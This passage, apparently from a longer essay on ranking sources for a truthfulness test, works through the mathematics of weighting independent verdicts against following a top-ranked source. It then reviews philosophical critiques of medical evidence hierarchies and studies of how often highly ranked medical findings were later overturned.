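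The mathematics of combining verdicts shows when Raz's argument works. Take a claim that is as likely to be true as false before anyone has looked into it. Suppose each source says either "true" or "false", is equally reliable on true and false claims, and makes its mistakes independently of the others. If a source is right with probability $p$, its verdict multiplies the odds in favour of that verdict by $p/(1-p)$. This is 9 for a source that is right 90% of the time and 4 for one that is right 80% of the time. Independent verdicts multiply, so their logarithms add up. With $x_i = +1$ if source $i$ says "true" and $x_i = -1$ if it says "false", the best policy is to label the claim true when

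$$\sum_i w_i x_i > 0, \qquad w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

In *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, Nitzan and Paroush (1982) studied this problem for groups such as a firm's three department heads, who share a goal but differ in ability. *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* credits the logarithmic weights to them and to Grofman and colleagues, who published the same result a year later. A source that is right half the time gets a weight of zero. One that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so when it calls a claim true, that counts as evidence that the claim is false.

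The top-source rule gives the same labels as the best weights when the top weight is larger than all the others put together:

$$w_1 > w_2 + w_3 + \dots + w_n$$

Following the highest-ranked source is the best policy only when its odds of being right exceed the product of the other sources' odds, assuming every source is right more than half the time. If that product is larger, the lower sources could all disagree with the top one and be more likely to be right. With only two sources, the better one always meets this condition, which is why Raz's argument works for one investor and one expert choosing between selling and not selling. With a third source, the condition can fail. If a source that is right 90% of the time says "true" and two that are right 80% of the time say "false", the odds are 16 to 9 that the claim is false.

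A longer ranking has to meet the condition at every level, because the top source won't cover some claims and the test will then follow the second. The required accuracy rises quickly with rank. In a ranking of five sources whose lowest is right 60% of the time, the other four, going up the ranking, must be right more than about 60%, 69%, 84% and 96% of the time. Five newspapers of similar quality would fall far short of these thresholds.

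The claims also have to be about evenly divided between true and false. In FactCheckQA, Bashlovkina and colleagues' collection of fact-checkers' verdicts, false claims outnumber true ones by about seven to one. If a source that is right 90% of the time called a randomly chosen claim from such a collection true, the odds that the claim was true would be only about 9 to 7. A grader should account for the collection's ratio of true to false claims before adding up the weights. More generally, *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* explains how the judges' abilities and the decision maker's preferences and biases determine whether it is best to follow a majority, a single expert or something in between.

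### One good source and three fair ones

Suppose the top source is right 90% of the time, three lower sources are each right 80% of the time, and all four give a verdict on every claim. The table shows the share of claims labeled correctly by following the top source and by weighing all four. The original weights are calculated as if these accuracies held for every claim and the sources were independent. The corrected weights are adjusted for what has changed in each row.

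| Situation | Top-source rule | Original weights | Corrected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sources are independent | 90.0% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| The three lower sources copy one another | 90.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| The top source is right only 60% of the time | 60.0% | 80.0% | 89.6% |

With natural logarithms, the top source has a weight of log 9 ≈ 2.20 and each lower source log 4 ≈ 1.39. If two lower sources disagree with the top one and the third agrees, the top source's side wins by 3.58 to 2.77. If all three disagree, they win by 4.16 to 2.20. Weighing therefore gives the right label either when the top source is right and at least one lower source agrees, or when the top source is wrong and all three lower ones are right:

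$$0.9 \times (1 - 0.2^3) + 0.1 \times 0.8^3 = 0.8928 + 0.0512 = 0.944$$

All three lower sources oppose the top one on only about 58 of 1,000 claims, but the top source is wrong on about 51 of those, so overruling it on these claims corrects a net 44 labels. A grader who weighs sources can also see how doubtful those claims are. The top-source rule labels a claim true whether all four sources say so or only the top one does, but the probability that the claim is true is 99.8% in the first case and 12% in the second.

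Weighing the sources also need not take four times as much work as following the top one. The top source can be overturned only if all the lower sources disagree with it, so the grader can stop as soon as one of them agrees. On average, she would look up 2.36 verdicts per claim.

In the second row, the three lower sources all repeat one report, which is right 80% of the time. The original weights count that report three times, so the group wins every disagreement with the top source, and the labels are also right only 80% of the time. Counting the group once, with a weight of 1.39, corrects this. The top source then wins every disagreement, as it does under the top-source rule.

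Real sources probably copy one another on some claims but not others. If the three lower-ranked sources share a report on a fraction $c$ of claims and are otherwise independent, the original weights give the correct label for a fraction $0.944 - 0.144c$ of claims. This falls below 90% when the sources copy on more than about 31% of claims. Graders who can't tell a copy from an independent report may therefore do better with the top-source rule.

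A propaganda network is an extreme case of copying. Suppose a grader thinks its pages are right 55% of the time, so each page gets a weight of 0.20. If she treats the pages as independent, eleven of them outweigh a source that is right 90% of the time.

The third row covers a class of claims on which the top source is much weaker than usual, while the lower sources are as good as ever and independent. The top-source rule now gives correct labels only 60% of the time. A grader who doesn't know about the weakness and keeps the original weights still does better, because three independent sources can overrule the top one:

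$$0.6 \times (1 - 0.2^3) + 0.4 \times 0.8^3 = 0.5952 + 0.2048 = 0.80$$

If she does know, she reduces the top source's weight to log 1.5 ≈ 0.41. That is too little to affect the outcome, since any majority among the lower three wins by at least 1.39. The labels are then right whenever at least two of the three are right:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

### When nobody knows the accuracies

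These calculations treat the accuracies as known, but a builder can usually only guess them or estimate them from past claims, and bad estimates can make weighing the sources worse than following the top one. *Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993) compares following the best judge with taking a simple majority when only the general spread of ability in a panel is known. Following the best judge was far more likely to be the best possible rule, especially in large panels. But both could be unlikely to be the best, since the comparison leaves out all the ways of weighing the judges that lie between the two.

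Psychologists have studied a close relative of the top-source rule called take-the-best. Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein described it in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (1996), using the question of which of two German cities has more inhabitants. A person using take-the-best checks clues, such as whether a city is the national capital or has a team in the top football league, starting with the clue that most reliably points to the larger city. The person answers using the first clue that distinguishes the cities and ignores the rest. In simulations of people with incomplete knowledge of the cities, take-the-best did at least as well as multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together.

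Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein repeated the contest on 20 data sets in *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?* (1999). On the data used to set up the methods, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new data, take-the-best was right 71% of the time and regression 68%. With many clues and few cases, regression had partly fitted its weights to chance patterns in the sample, which did not help it predict new cases.

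*Fast, Frugal, and Fit* (2002), by Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage, explains when ignoring lower-ranked clues doesn't reduce accuracy. If each clue's weight exceeds the sum of all the weights below it, take-the-best, which follows the highest-ranked clue that distinguishes the options, always gives the same answer as the weighted sum. A ranking of sources must meet the same condition when some of them may not address the question.

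This is good evidence that simple rules can beat careful weighing when data are scarce. It is weaker evidence for rankings, because a rule that gave every clue the same weight scored 69% on new data in the 1999 contest, two points behind take-the-best. Take-the-best also learns the order of its clues from cases with known answers, so someone who ranks institutions by reputation instead has no reason to expect the same results.

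### Where the rule wins

The top-source rule is therefore most useful when the lower sources get their information from the top one. A statistics office publishes the unemployment rate and newspapers repeat it, so a newspaper that prints a different figure has probably made a mistake. Even forty newspapers could print the same wrong figure if they all copied it from one news agency. In such cases, a grader would learn almost nothing from looking up the lower sources.

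Following the top source also works when it is far more accurate than the rest. To outweigh three independent sources that all disagree with it and are each right 80% of the time, it must be right more than 98.5% of the time, because its odds of being right must exceed their combined odds of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1. A parliament's official record of a vote might be that accurate, but a newspaper or a panel of experts on a disputed question is unlikely to be.

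Many sources are only partly independent of one another. If three health agencies review the same trials, a flaw in the trials could mislead all three, but their different reviewers may catch one another's mistakes. Their agreement should count for more than one verdict and less than three, and the test builder has to judge how much more. If she has no basis for that judgement, following the highest-ranked source at least lets her avoid choosing an arbitrary weight.

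None of this helps if the ranking is wrong for the claims being tested, and a good overall record can hide that. A source that is right on 90% of claims overall might be right on 93% in most subjects but only 60% in a subject that makes up a tenth of the test. The rule would mislabel four in ten claims in that subject, and the test's builder would discover this only by checking the source's record in each subject.

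## What do philosophers of science object to in rankings of evidence?

Doctors have used fixed rankings for decades, and philosophers have criticised them for more than twenty years. These rankings order kinds of study rather than institutions. Stegenga (2013), in *Down with the Hierarchies*, describes an evidence hierarchy as a ranking of methods by how prone they are to systematic bias, which is error that tends to push results in one direction. He reprints one from the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine. Slightly simplified, it runs as follows:

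| Level | Kind of evidence | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Randomised trials, with reviews of several trials above single ones | Chance decides which patients get which treatment |
| 2 | Cohort studies | Researchers follow groups of people who happen to receive different treatments |
| 3 | Case–control studies | Researchers compare people who have a disease with people who don't, and look for differences in their pasts |
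| 4 | Case series | Doctors describe several patients, without a comparison group |
| 5 | Expert opinion | Experts rely on experience, physiology or laboratory research |

*Hierarchies of Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Blunt, 2015) examines such rankings. Blunt had counted more than 80, according to Science News' *Philosophical critique exposes flaws in medical evidence hierarchies*, and by 2020 he had found 195. Nearly all place trials above observational studies, in which researchers record patients' treatments without choosing them, and place everything else lower still. They differ on many details, such as whether to include animal research.

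*The Pyramid Schema* (Blunt, 2026) traces the idea of ranking evidence to the epidemiologist Archie Cochrane, who championed randomised trials in a 1972 book. A Canadian task force on health check-ups published the first recognisable hierarchy in 1979, with expert committees in the bottom tier. Evidence-based medicine, a movement that wanted doctors to rely on research rather than seniority, became prominent in 1992 and adopted hierarchies a few years later. By 2001, one of its main handbooks treated a hierarchy as one of the movement's two founding principles.

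Many people know the hierarchy as a pyramid. Martin Mellish drew the first one in the winter of 1996–97 for an online course for medical students, and says it took him twenty minutes. He chose the shape partly because the laboratory work and case reports at the bottom suggest the questions that trials later answer. Most authors who copied the pyramid dropped that idea and treated the lower levels as simply worse.

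### Good methods and bad studies

Stegenga's most basic objection is that hierarchies rank methods in the abstract, while doctors have to use particular studies. An ideal randomised trial would justify a firm conclusion about cause and effect, but real trials fall short of that ideal, sometimes by a long way.

His example is RECORD, a trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. Smaller trials had suggested that the drug caused heart disease and death, and its manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, started RECORD in response. The main outcome combined all deaths and hospital admissions from any cardiovascular cause, very likely including many that had nothing to do with the drug. Counting unrelated events makes a harmful drug look safer. Suppose a drug doubled the admissions it could affect, from 10 to 20, and each group also had 100 unrelated admissions. Total admissions would rise by only 9%, from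 110 to 120. RECORD's participants were also unusually healthy. Their heart attack rate was about 40% of the rate among comparable people outside the trial.

Stegenga also cites two surveys of trial quality. The first covered 107 trials of a single treatment, and for 85% of them it was unclear whether the staff enrolling patients could have known which treatment the next patient would get. The second covered 127 trials, and only 15% had reports that described how patients were randomised. Some of these trials may have been better than their reports suggest, but readers cannot tell which.

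Defenders can reply that they consider trials more reliable than other studies only when other things are equal. Stegenga answers that other things often aren't equal, and that a large, careful observational study can be more convincing than a poor trial. The first evidence that smoking causes lung cancer came from large observational studies.

### What "stronger" means

This dispute depends on what it means to place one method above another. Jerkert (2021), in *On the Meaning of Medical Evidence Hierarchies*, distinguishes four readings. Applied to trials and observational studies, they are:

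- Non-overlapping: every trial provides stronger evidence than every observational study. In an even stricter version, one trial outweighs any number of observational studies combined.
- Other things equal: a trial provides stronger evidence than an observational study that is like it in all other relevant respects.
- Typical: the median trial, or the most common sort of trial, provides stronger evidence than its observational counterpart.
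- Ideal: the best trial that researchers could realistically run provides stronger evidence than the best observational study they could realistically run.

Jerkert rejects the non-overlapping reading for expert panels with months to examine the evidence, because both kinds of study vary too much in quality. He allows that it may suit a doctor with only a few minutes. One handbook for busy doctors advised them to stop reading any study that wasn't randomised.

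The "other things equal" reading is hard to apply. Trials usually have strict rules about who can take part, and observational studies usually don't, so few real pairs of studies differ only in randomisation. It is even harder to say what would make a trial and a piece of physiological reasoning "otherwise equal". Jerkert finds the typical and ideal readings more plausible.

But a method that is typically stronger can easily be weaker in a particular case. Suppose experts could score the strength of every study, and that trials averaged 60 points and observational studies 50, with both sets of scores following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. If a reader picked one study of each kind at random, the observational study would be stronger about 24% of the time. A reader who knew nothing else about the two studies should still bet on the trial, but one who could check how the researchers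 had carried them out would have little reason to rely on the average.

The ideal reading doesn't help compare two flawed studies either, since it compares only the best studies of each kind. Ignoring every lower-ranked study is justified only under the strictest version of the non-overlapping reading, the one Jerkert finds least credible. The top-source rule has the same structure.

### Does randomisation balance the groups?

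The usual argument for putting randomised trials at the top is that randomisation makes the comparison fair. If healthier patients chose the new drug, they might recover sooner even if it did nothing. Their better health would be what the philosopher Jonathan Fuller calls a confounding cause, another cause of the outcome that could explain the difference between the groups. Researchers can match the groups for age or weight, but not for causes nobody has thought of. Many people believe randomisation deals with these too.

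Worrall (2002), in *What Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine?*, denies that it does. Even if any one factor is unlikely to end up unbalanced, there may be indefinitely many factors, so the chance that at least one is unbalanced may be high. With 50 independent factors, for example, each with a 5% chance of a serious imbalance, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

Senn (2012), in *Randomization, ratios and rationality*, took up this argument on behalf of trials. As a statistician, he doesn't claim that the groups will match. In *Randomisation is not about balance, nor about homogeneity but about randomness* (2020), he agrees that randomisation can't guarantee that the treatment caused the difference between them. His reply, according to Maziarz, in *Randomized experiments and causal inference*, is that Worrall confuses a statement about the probable effects of imbalance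 with a demand for perfect balance. Maziarz adds that researchers need only the combined influence of all the factors to be similar in the two groups. In a simple model, the difference that a trial observes is

$$\text{observed difference} = \text{treatment effect} + \sum_j \gamma_j d_j$$

where $d_j$ is the difference between the groups in factor $j$ and $\gamma_j$ is that factor's effect on the outcome. An excess of smokers in one group might offset an excess of older patients in the other.

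The number of factors matters less than Worrall suggests, because together they can't produce more variation than there is among the patients. Suppose recovery times have a standard deviation of 10 days. With 200 patients in each group, the chance difference between the group averages has a standard deviation of

$$10 \times \sqrt{2/200} = 1 \text{ day}$$

This is true whether five causes or five thousand produce the variation. With 800 patients in each group, it falls to half a day. Researchers can therefore calculate how likely chance is to mislead them by a given amount, including through factors they don't know about. Imbalances remain possible, but this seems a good answer to the argument from the number of factors.

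Worrall himself accepts one argument for randomisation as "cast-iron". Doctors who choose which patients get a new drug may steer the frailest away from it, perhaps without realising, and so make the drug look better than it is. Random allocation prevents this. Worrall adds that any other way of keeping the doctors' preferences out of the choice would work as well.

He is less impressed by the claim that observational studies have a poor track record. Research from the 1970s and 1980s found that they gave more optimistic results than trials of the same treatments, but this is evidence of exaggeration only if the trials were right. Two reviews in 2000 found little systematic difference between trials and well-designed observational studies. Those reviews could cover only treatments studied both ways, so their findings may not apply to others. Borgerson (2009), in *Valuing Evidence*, also rejects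 the claims that higher-ranked methods are less biased and that they give special access to causes.

Worrall thinks downgrading all evidence from outside randomised trials can lead to deaths. More than 80% of newborn babies with a severe lung condition used to die. In the late 1970s a team in Michigan began treating them with a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, and fewer than 20% of the babies it treated died. The team was already fairly sure the machine worked but expected colleagues to give that evidence little weight, so it ran a randomised trial that shifted the odds towards whichever treatment was succeeding. The one baby who received conventional treatment died. Eleven received the new treatment, two of them after the trial had officially ended, and all survived. Critics complained that a single patient on conventional treatment was too few and called for more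 randomised trials.

The epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto partly defended the demand for trials. Worrall reports that they argued biased selection of patients can't plausibly create a tenfold difference in outcomes but can easily create a twofold one. Many valuable treatments have moderate effects, so doctors need trials to tell those effects from bias, though they can often do without trials when an effect is very large.

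### Other patients and other questions

Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, accepts that an ideal trial can prove that a treatment works for the people in it. As Stegenga presents her objection, a doctor wants to know whether the treatment will work for different people, who may be older or have other illnesses, and it may work differently outside the controlled setting of a trial. Strict entry rules can make a trial a worse guide to how other people will respond, even when they help it show what happened to its participants.

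A doctor may also want to know whether a treatment is dangerous. Stegenga argues that researchers usually design trials to detect benefits, which makes the trials worse at detecting harms. Most serious harms are discovered after a drug is on sale, through reports from doctors, which rank near the bottom of the usual hierarchy. Someone who used the hierarchy to check the claim "this drug is safe" could therefore prefer the evidence least likely to reveal a harm.

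Defenders of rankings can accept much of this. As Jerkert notes, many people on both sides agree that the right order depends on the question, so defenders could use one hierarchy for benefits and another for harms. Applying results to new patients is a problem for observational studies too, so that problem alone isn't a reason to rank those studies higher. But someone still has to decide which hierarchy suits the question and whether a study's participants were similar enough to the patients who need treatment, and the ranking can't settle either matter.

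### How a treatment works

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson hold that researchers need two kinds of evidence to establish that one thing causes another. The first is a correlation, such as faster recovery among patients who took a drug. The second is evidence of a mechanism that could produce the correlation, such as laboratory work showing that the drug kills the bacterium responsible. The University of Kent's *Challenging the hierarchy of evidence* describes how Williamson, Michael Wilde and colleagues developed this view into an approach called EBM+. They want researchers to treat studies of mechanisms, including test-tube research, on a par with trials. In their view, a correlation in a sample could reflect biased sampling or an unmeasured factor, and a plausible mechanism makes those explanations less likely.

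Proponents of evidence-based medicine had reason to distrust reasoning from mechanisms, since many treatments that should work in theory don't, and a clever expert can propose a mechanism for almost anything. Jeremy Howick, a philosopher who defends a qualified version of the hierarchy, accepts such reasoning only when there are no important gaps in what researchers know about the mechanisms.

The claim that both kinds of evidence are always necessary seems too strong. If several large, careful trials showed that a drug saved lives, it would be odd to deny that it worked just because nobody knew how. But evidence of a mechanism can still matter. Science News points out that a biologically implausible result deserves extra suspicion, and a reader who looks only at the highest-ranked study will miss that warning.

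Hierarchies also provide no way to combine different kinds of evidence. Stegenga says that users normally ignore the lower levels, and that even newer systems have no method for combining a trial, an observational study and a laboratory result. Meta-analysis uses statistics to pool the results of several studies, but usually studies of one kind. Stegenga argues that it leaves researchers so many choices that different teams can reach opposite conclusions on the same question.

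The philosopher Bennett Holman replied to such criticisms in his paper *In Defense of Meta-Analysis*. Defenders of meta-analysis can point out that researchers usually have to state which studies they included and how they weighted them, so others can see why two analyses disagree. That is much harder when a committee weighs the evidence informally. So the fact that researchers can make different choices is a better reason to check a meta-analysis than to prefer a committee's judgment.

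### What hierarchies are useful for

Blunt distinguishes several uses of evidence hierarchies. Doctors use them to decide what to read first, to judge the evidence they find and to decide how strongly to recommend a treatment. Government bodies use them to make staff assess studies consistently.

Deciding what to read first is the easiest of these uses to defend. A doctor with ten minutes will probably learn more from a review of trials than from a single patient's case, and loses only some time if the review is poor. Consistency is useful too, for much the same reason that it appeals to test builders, but two officials who apply the same list can make the same mistake.

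Blunt mainly objects to moving directly from a high-ranked study to a strong recommendation. Trials mainly measure average effects. Suppose one painkiller reduces every patient's pain by 10 points, while another reduces it by 20 points in half of patients and does nothing for the rest. Both reduce pain by 10 points on average, but a doctor would want to know which patients respond to the second drug. *Two dogmas of evidence hierarchies* argues that predicting one patient's response from the average alone assumes that the treatment affects everyone alike, an assumption that needs its own evidence.

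He also found no convincing evidence that using hierarchies improves patients' care. This is a weak reason to switch to an alternative, which may be equally untested, but it undercuts the claim that doctors should accept hierarchies because of their results.

### Does GRADE still count as a fixed ranking?

The most widely used attempt to answer these objections is the GRADE rating system. Jerkert reports that more than 100 organisations say they rely on it. GRADE has four levels, "high", "moderate", "low" and "very low". Evidence from trials starts as "high" and evidence from observational studies as "low". Assessors can then lower the rating if, for example, the results are imprecise or inconsistent, or the evidence bears only indirectly on the question. They can raise the rating of an observational study by up to two levels, for instance when the effect is very large. An observational study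 can therefore finish above a trial. Jerkert thinks this fits the typical reading best.

The lower starting rating for observational studies still matters. If a trial and an observational study each lose one level for the same flaw, the trial finishes at "moderate" and the observational study at "very low", unless assessors find a reason to raise the observational study's rating.

Stegenga argues that GRADE is already no longer a true hierarchy, since it takes several properties into account, and that its users should abandon what remains of the hierarchy. He prefers tools that score a study on many questions, such as one with 24 items on design, blinding and statistical analysis. Scores can always be turned into a ranking, but the ranking omits the size of the differences between them. If three studies score 90, 88 and 40, ranking them 1, 2 and 3 hides that the first two are nearly equal.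 GRADE's users are also limited to adjusting by one or two levels for each problem, while the designers of a scoring tool can give each property whatever weight they think it deserves.

That freedom means someone has to choose the weights, and badly chosen weights can do worse than a simple order, as the comparison of take-the-best with regression showed. Stegenga acknowledges that scoring tools have problems too. He shows formally that rankings contain less information, but not that people will use the extra information well.

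Blunt disagrees with Stegenga about whether GRADE is a hierarchy. Blunt calls any procedure a hierarchy if it treats study design as the first or most important consideration, and GRADE does. But GRADE isn't the kind of fixed ranking that the top-source rule requires, because it sets only the starting points in advance.

Howick defends hierarchies but reaches a similar conclusion. He noticed that doctors are rightly confident in some treatments that nobody has tested in a randomised trial, and proposed weighing all sufficiently good evidence together. Stegenga objects that people disagree about what is "sufficiently good" and that Howick doesn't explain how to do the weighing. In a 2017 paper that Jerkert quotes, Howick and a co-author defend a narrower rule, which is to side with a well-conducted trial when it conflicts with a well-conducted observational study. This is a reasonable tie-break,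 but a reader can apply it only after checking that both studies are good.

Simple lists remain popular. In *Are hierarchies history?*, Blunt found that people who searched Google for evidence hierarchies also searched for several list-style versions, while GRADE did not appear among the related searches. Search traffic is a crude measure of medical practice, but it suggests that people keep using simple rankings even after theorists have replaced them.

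### From methods to speakers

Ranking sources means ranking speakers, which changes the force of these objections. Medical hierarchies put expert opinion at the bottom, but a source ranking often puts an official body of experts at the top. *The Authority of Evidence-Based Medicine*, an essay on Blunt's website, describes the movement's early hostility to authority. One of its founders, David Sackett, suspected that doctors' knowledge grew more outdated the longer they had been out of medical school, and a study he helped run in 1984 supported this. A 2005 review of 60 studies found that in half of them, more experienced doctors knew less or had patients who fared worse.

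The two kinds of ranking conflict less than this suggests, because official health bodies such as the World Health Organization and Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence use evidence hierarchies themselves. A test builder who ranks these bodies first may therefore get verdicts that rest on reviews of trials. But the same agency might publish one statement after a systematic review and another after a committee meeting with almost no data. A source ranking would give both statements the same rank, although a medical hierarchy would put them at opposite ends.

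The dispute over randomisation doesn't apply to rankings of sources, because institutions have nothing equivalent to random assignment. Source rankings therefore have less support than medical ones. Defenders of trials can explain why random assignment keeps doctors' preferences out of the comparison, whatever the drug. A statistics office has data and trained staff in its favour, but it can become less reliable, in a way that a method can't, if a government puts pressure on it or replaces its director.

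Blunt's point about averages also mostly doesn't apply here, because a fact like the height of a mountain is the same for everyone. It still applies to claims about treatments, because "this drug works" may be true for some people and false for others.

Stegenga's complaint about combining evidence is weaker against rankings of speakers. A randomised trial can't incorporate a laboratory result, but an agency can read the trials, observational studies and laboratory work and reach a verdict on all of them. If it has done so competently, a grader who ignores lower-ranked sources loses little, much as Grundmann argued about laypeople and experts. The grader loses more if the agency looked at only some of the evidence or reached its verdict before the latest studies came out.

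The objections about particular cases apply fully to rankings of speakers. A good institution can issue a bad statement, just as a good method can produce a bad study. An institution that is typically more reliable than another may be less reliable on a particular claim, and the best ranking for questions about vaccines may be wrong for questions about trade. Cartwright's worry also applies, since a national agency may be right about a treatment's value in its own country and wrong about its value elsewhere.

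Blunt's essay also argues that the founders of evidence-based medicine broke their own rule. They told doctors not to accept claims on authority, but their hierarchy of evidence rested on their own authority and that of their discipline, clinical epidemiology, rather than on experiments showing that it helped patients. Someone who draws up a ranking of sources could easily do the same by relying on reputation. But a source ranking would be easier to check, because its builder can look at each source's past verdicts. Showing that a medical hierarchy improves patients' health would take a large study comparing doctors who use it with doctors who don't.

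## How often has top-ranked medical evidence been overturned?

An easier way to check a hierarchy is to take old findings, note how highly the evidence for each one ranked, and see which ones later research confirmed. Ioannidis (2005) did this in *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research* for 49 studies of treatments. Each study had appeared in a leading medical journal between 1990 and 2003 and had more than 1,000 citations. In 45 of them, the researchers had concluded that the treatment worked.

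Ioannidis compared these conclusions with other studies that were of similar size, larger or better controlled. He called a finding contradicted if the other research showed that the treatment didn't work. He called it too strong if, for example, the benefit turned out to be half as large as first reported, or less. Sorted by type of study, his results were:

| Outcome | Randomised trials | Other studies |
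|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | 3 | 4 |
| Too strong | 6 | 1 |
| Confirmed | 19 | 1 |
| Not properly retested | 11 | 0 |
| Total | 39 | 6 |

Of the 28 trials that other researchers had retested, 9 (32%) fell short, but only 3 (11%) were wrong about whether the treatment worked. Five of the six other studies fell short. Trials therefore held up better, which supports the hierarchy, but small trials were less reliable. The trials that fell short had a median of 624 participants, against 2,165 for the rest. In one trial with 200 patients, an antibody appeared to nearly halve deaths from a severe infection, but a trial more than ten times as large found no benefit.

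The one lower-ranked finding that held up came from a report on 22 leukaemia patients with no comparison group, a type of study near the bottom of the hierarchy. A later trial confirmed that the treatment worked.

The figure of five out of six probably exaggerates the weakness of observational research. Ioannidis compared trials only with other trials at least 30% of their size, but he let any later trial, however small, count against an observational study. He therefore assumed part of what the hierarchy asserts, and he acknowledges that the later studies weren't necessarily right. The sample was also small, and two of the six studies were about the same vitamin.

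### Accepted treatments that failed

Other researchers have started from established treatments rather than famous papers. They look for trials of these treatments and count a "medical reversal" when a treatment proves no better than an older or lesser one. *A decade of reversal* (2013) covers one leading journal. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) extended the search, and *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* applies a similar method to cancer research.

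| Study | Journals | Tests of established practices | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A decade of reversal* | One general journal, 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | Three general journals, 2003–2017 (one only from 2011) | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* | Leading cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 | 13% |

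One reversal concerned thigh-length compression stockings, which national guidelines recommended for preventing blood clots after a stroke. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, 10% of those who wore the stockings developed clots, compared with 10.5% of those who didn't. The stockings also caused problems such as skin damage.

These reversals mostly support the hierarchy. Herrera-Perez and colleagues note that doctors adopt many practices because of observational data or a plausible mechanism, and in these cases randomised trials corrected them. The counts show how often widely accepted treatments can fail, but not how often trials are wrong.

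A reversal doesn't always prove that a treatment is useless. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a trial of yearly breast screening for women in their forties as a reversal because it found no statistically significant reduction in deaths from breast cancer. But the screened group had 17% fewer such deaths, with a margin of error from 34% fewer to 4% more, so screening might have saved many lives even though the trial couldn't show it. The researchers dropped 19 apparent reversals that systematic reviews had refuted. Of the 396 that remained, reviews confirmed 209 and were inconclusive on 109, and the other 78 had no review.

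The shares in the table vary threefold because they depend on which journals the researchers searched and which treatments somebody had thought worth testing. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 accepted treatments don't work. If doctors test 50 treatments that they suspect, and 20 of those don't work, the reversal rate is 40%, although only 5% of all accepted treatments don't work. Editors may also prefer surprising results. These figures therefore don't measure the error rate of medicine, let alone that of the claims in a truthfulness test.

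### Hormones and the heart

The standard example of a trial correcting observational studies concerns hormone replacement therapy. Ioannidis recounts that in the Nurses' Health Study, which followed 48,470 women, those who took hormones after the menopause had a 44% lower risk of coronary heart disease. Herrera-Perez and colleagues report that by the 1990s hormones were the most commonly prescribed medicines. In 2002, the Women's Health Initiative, a trial of 16,608 women, reported that a combination of oestrogen and progestin raised the risk of coronary events by 29%.

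A grader who ranked trials first would have changed her label after that trial, while one who went by the number of participants would have kept the label that the nurses' study supported. But ranking trials first would have misled her in 1995, when a trial of 875 women found that hormones improved cholesterol and other markers of heart disease, and the investigators inferred a major health benefit. The markers did improve, but the women's hearts did not benefit. The trial ranked high in the hierarchy, but it had measured only markers, which were not enough to support the claim.

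The nurses' data were also better than the original conclusion suggested. In 2008, the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed them as if they came from a trial, following each woman from the time she started taking hormones. They concluded that most of the remaining disagreement came from differences in time since menopause and length of follow-up.

Conflicts this large are unusual. Toews, Anglemyer and colleagues (2024), in *Healthcare outcomes assessed with observational study designs*, compared the two kinds of research for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical studies. They combined 34 earlier comparisons and calculated

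$$\text{ratio of ratios} = \frac{\text{relative effect in trials}}{\text{relative effect in observational studies}}$$

A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement between observational studies and trials. The review's estimate was 1.08, with a margin of error from 1.01 to 1.15. If observational studies suggested that a drug cut a risk to 0.75 times its usual level, trials would put it at about 0.81. The 2014 version of the review had nearly the same result, and the update left its conclusions unchanged.

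For hormones and heart disease, the same calculation gives 1.29 / 0.56 ≈ 2.3. An average close to 1 can hide such conflicts, because observational studies that are too optimistic offset others that are too pessimistic. In 11 of the 34 comparisons, trials and observational studies did not agree on average. Toews and colleagues rated the certainty of their evidence as low, partly because most of the earlier comparisons had weaknesses in their methods.

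### Asking the same question

Some of these disagreements arise because the two kinds of study answer different questions. To find out how many, Wang and Schneeweiss tried to reproduce 32 drug trials using American insurance records. They published the results of this project, RCT-DUPLICATE, in 2023 as *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*. For each trial, they selected patients who would have qualified for it and had just started one of the drugs. They matched the two groups on more than 100 characteristics and registered their plan before comparing outcomes.

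The correlation between the trials' results and the imitations' results was 0.82. Their conclusions about statistical significance were compatible in 75% of cases. In the 16 cases where the records allowed a close imitation, the correlation was 0.93 and the conclusions were compatible 94% of the time. In the other 16, the figures were 0.53 and 56%.

One pair of studies gave significant results in opposite directions. In the IMPACT trial, a treatment for chronic lung disease reduced the rate of bad outcomes by 15%, but in the insurance records the rate was 13% higher with the treatment. Patients who joined the trial had to stop their existing medication, which may have made some of them worse for a while. Duke University's *FDA Webinar on the RCT DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026) calls this kind of design "take-away-what-works". The trial's result may be correct for patients who stopped their old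 medication, but a doctor treating other patients would want to know what the insurance records showed.

Wang and Schneeweiss chose trials that seemed possible to imitate, so ordinary observational studies probably do worse. They also devised the split between close and loose imitations afterwards, which makes it less convincing than a planned comparison. But two of the trials were still running when they made their predictions, and both predictions agreed with the results on all three of the project's measures.

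### Reviews built on weak studies

Many hierarchies put meta-analyses above single trials. Psychologists can check meta-analyses against large replications, in which many laboratories run the same experiment following a plan they published in advance. Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020) compared the two methods for 15 psychological effects and found that the effects were about three times as large in the meta-analyses as in the replications.

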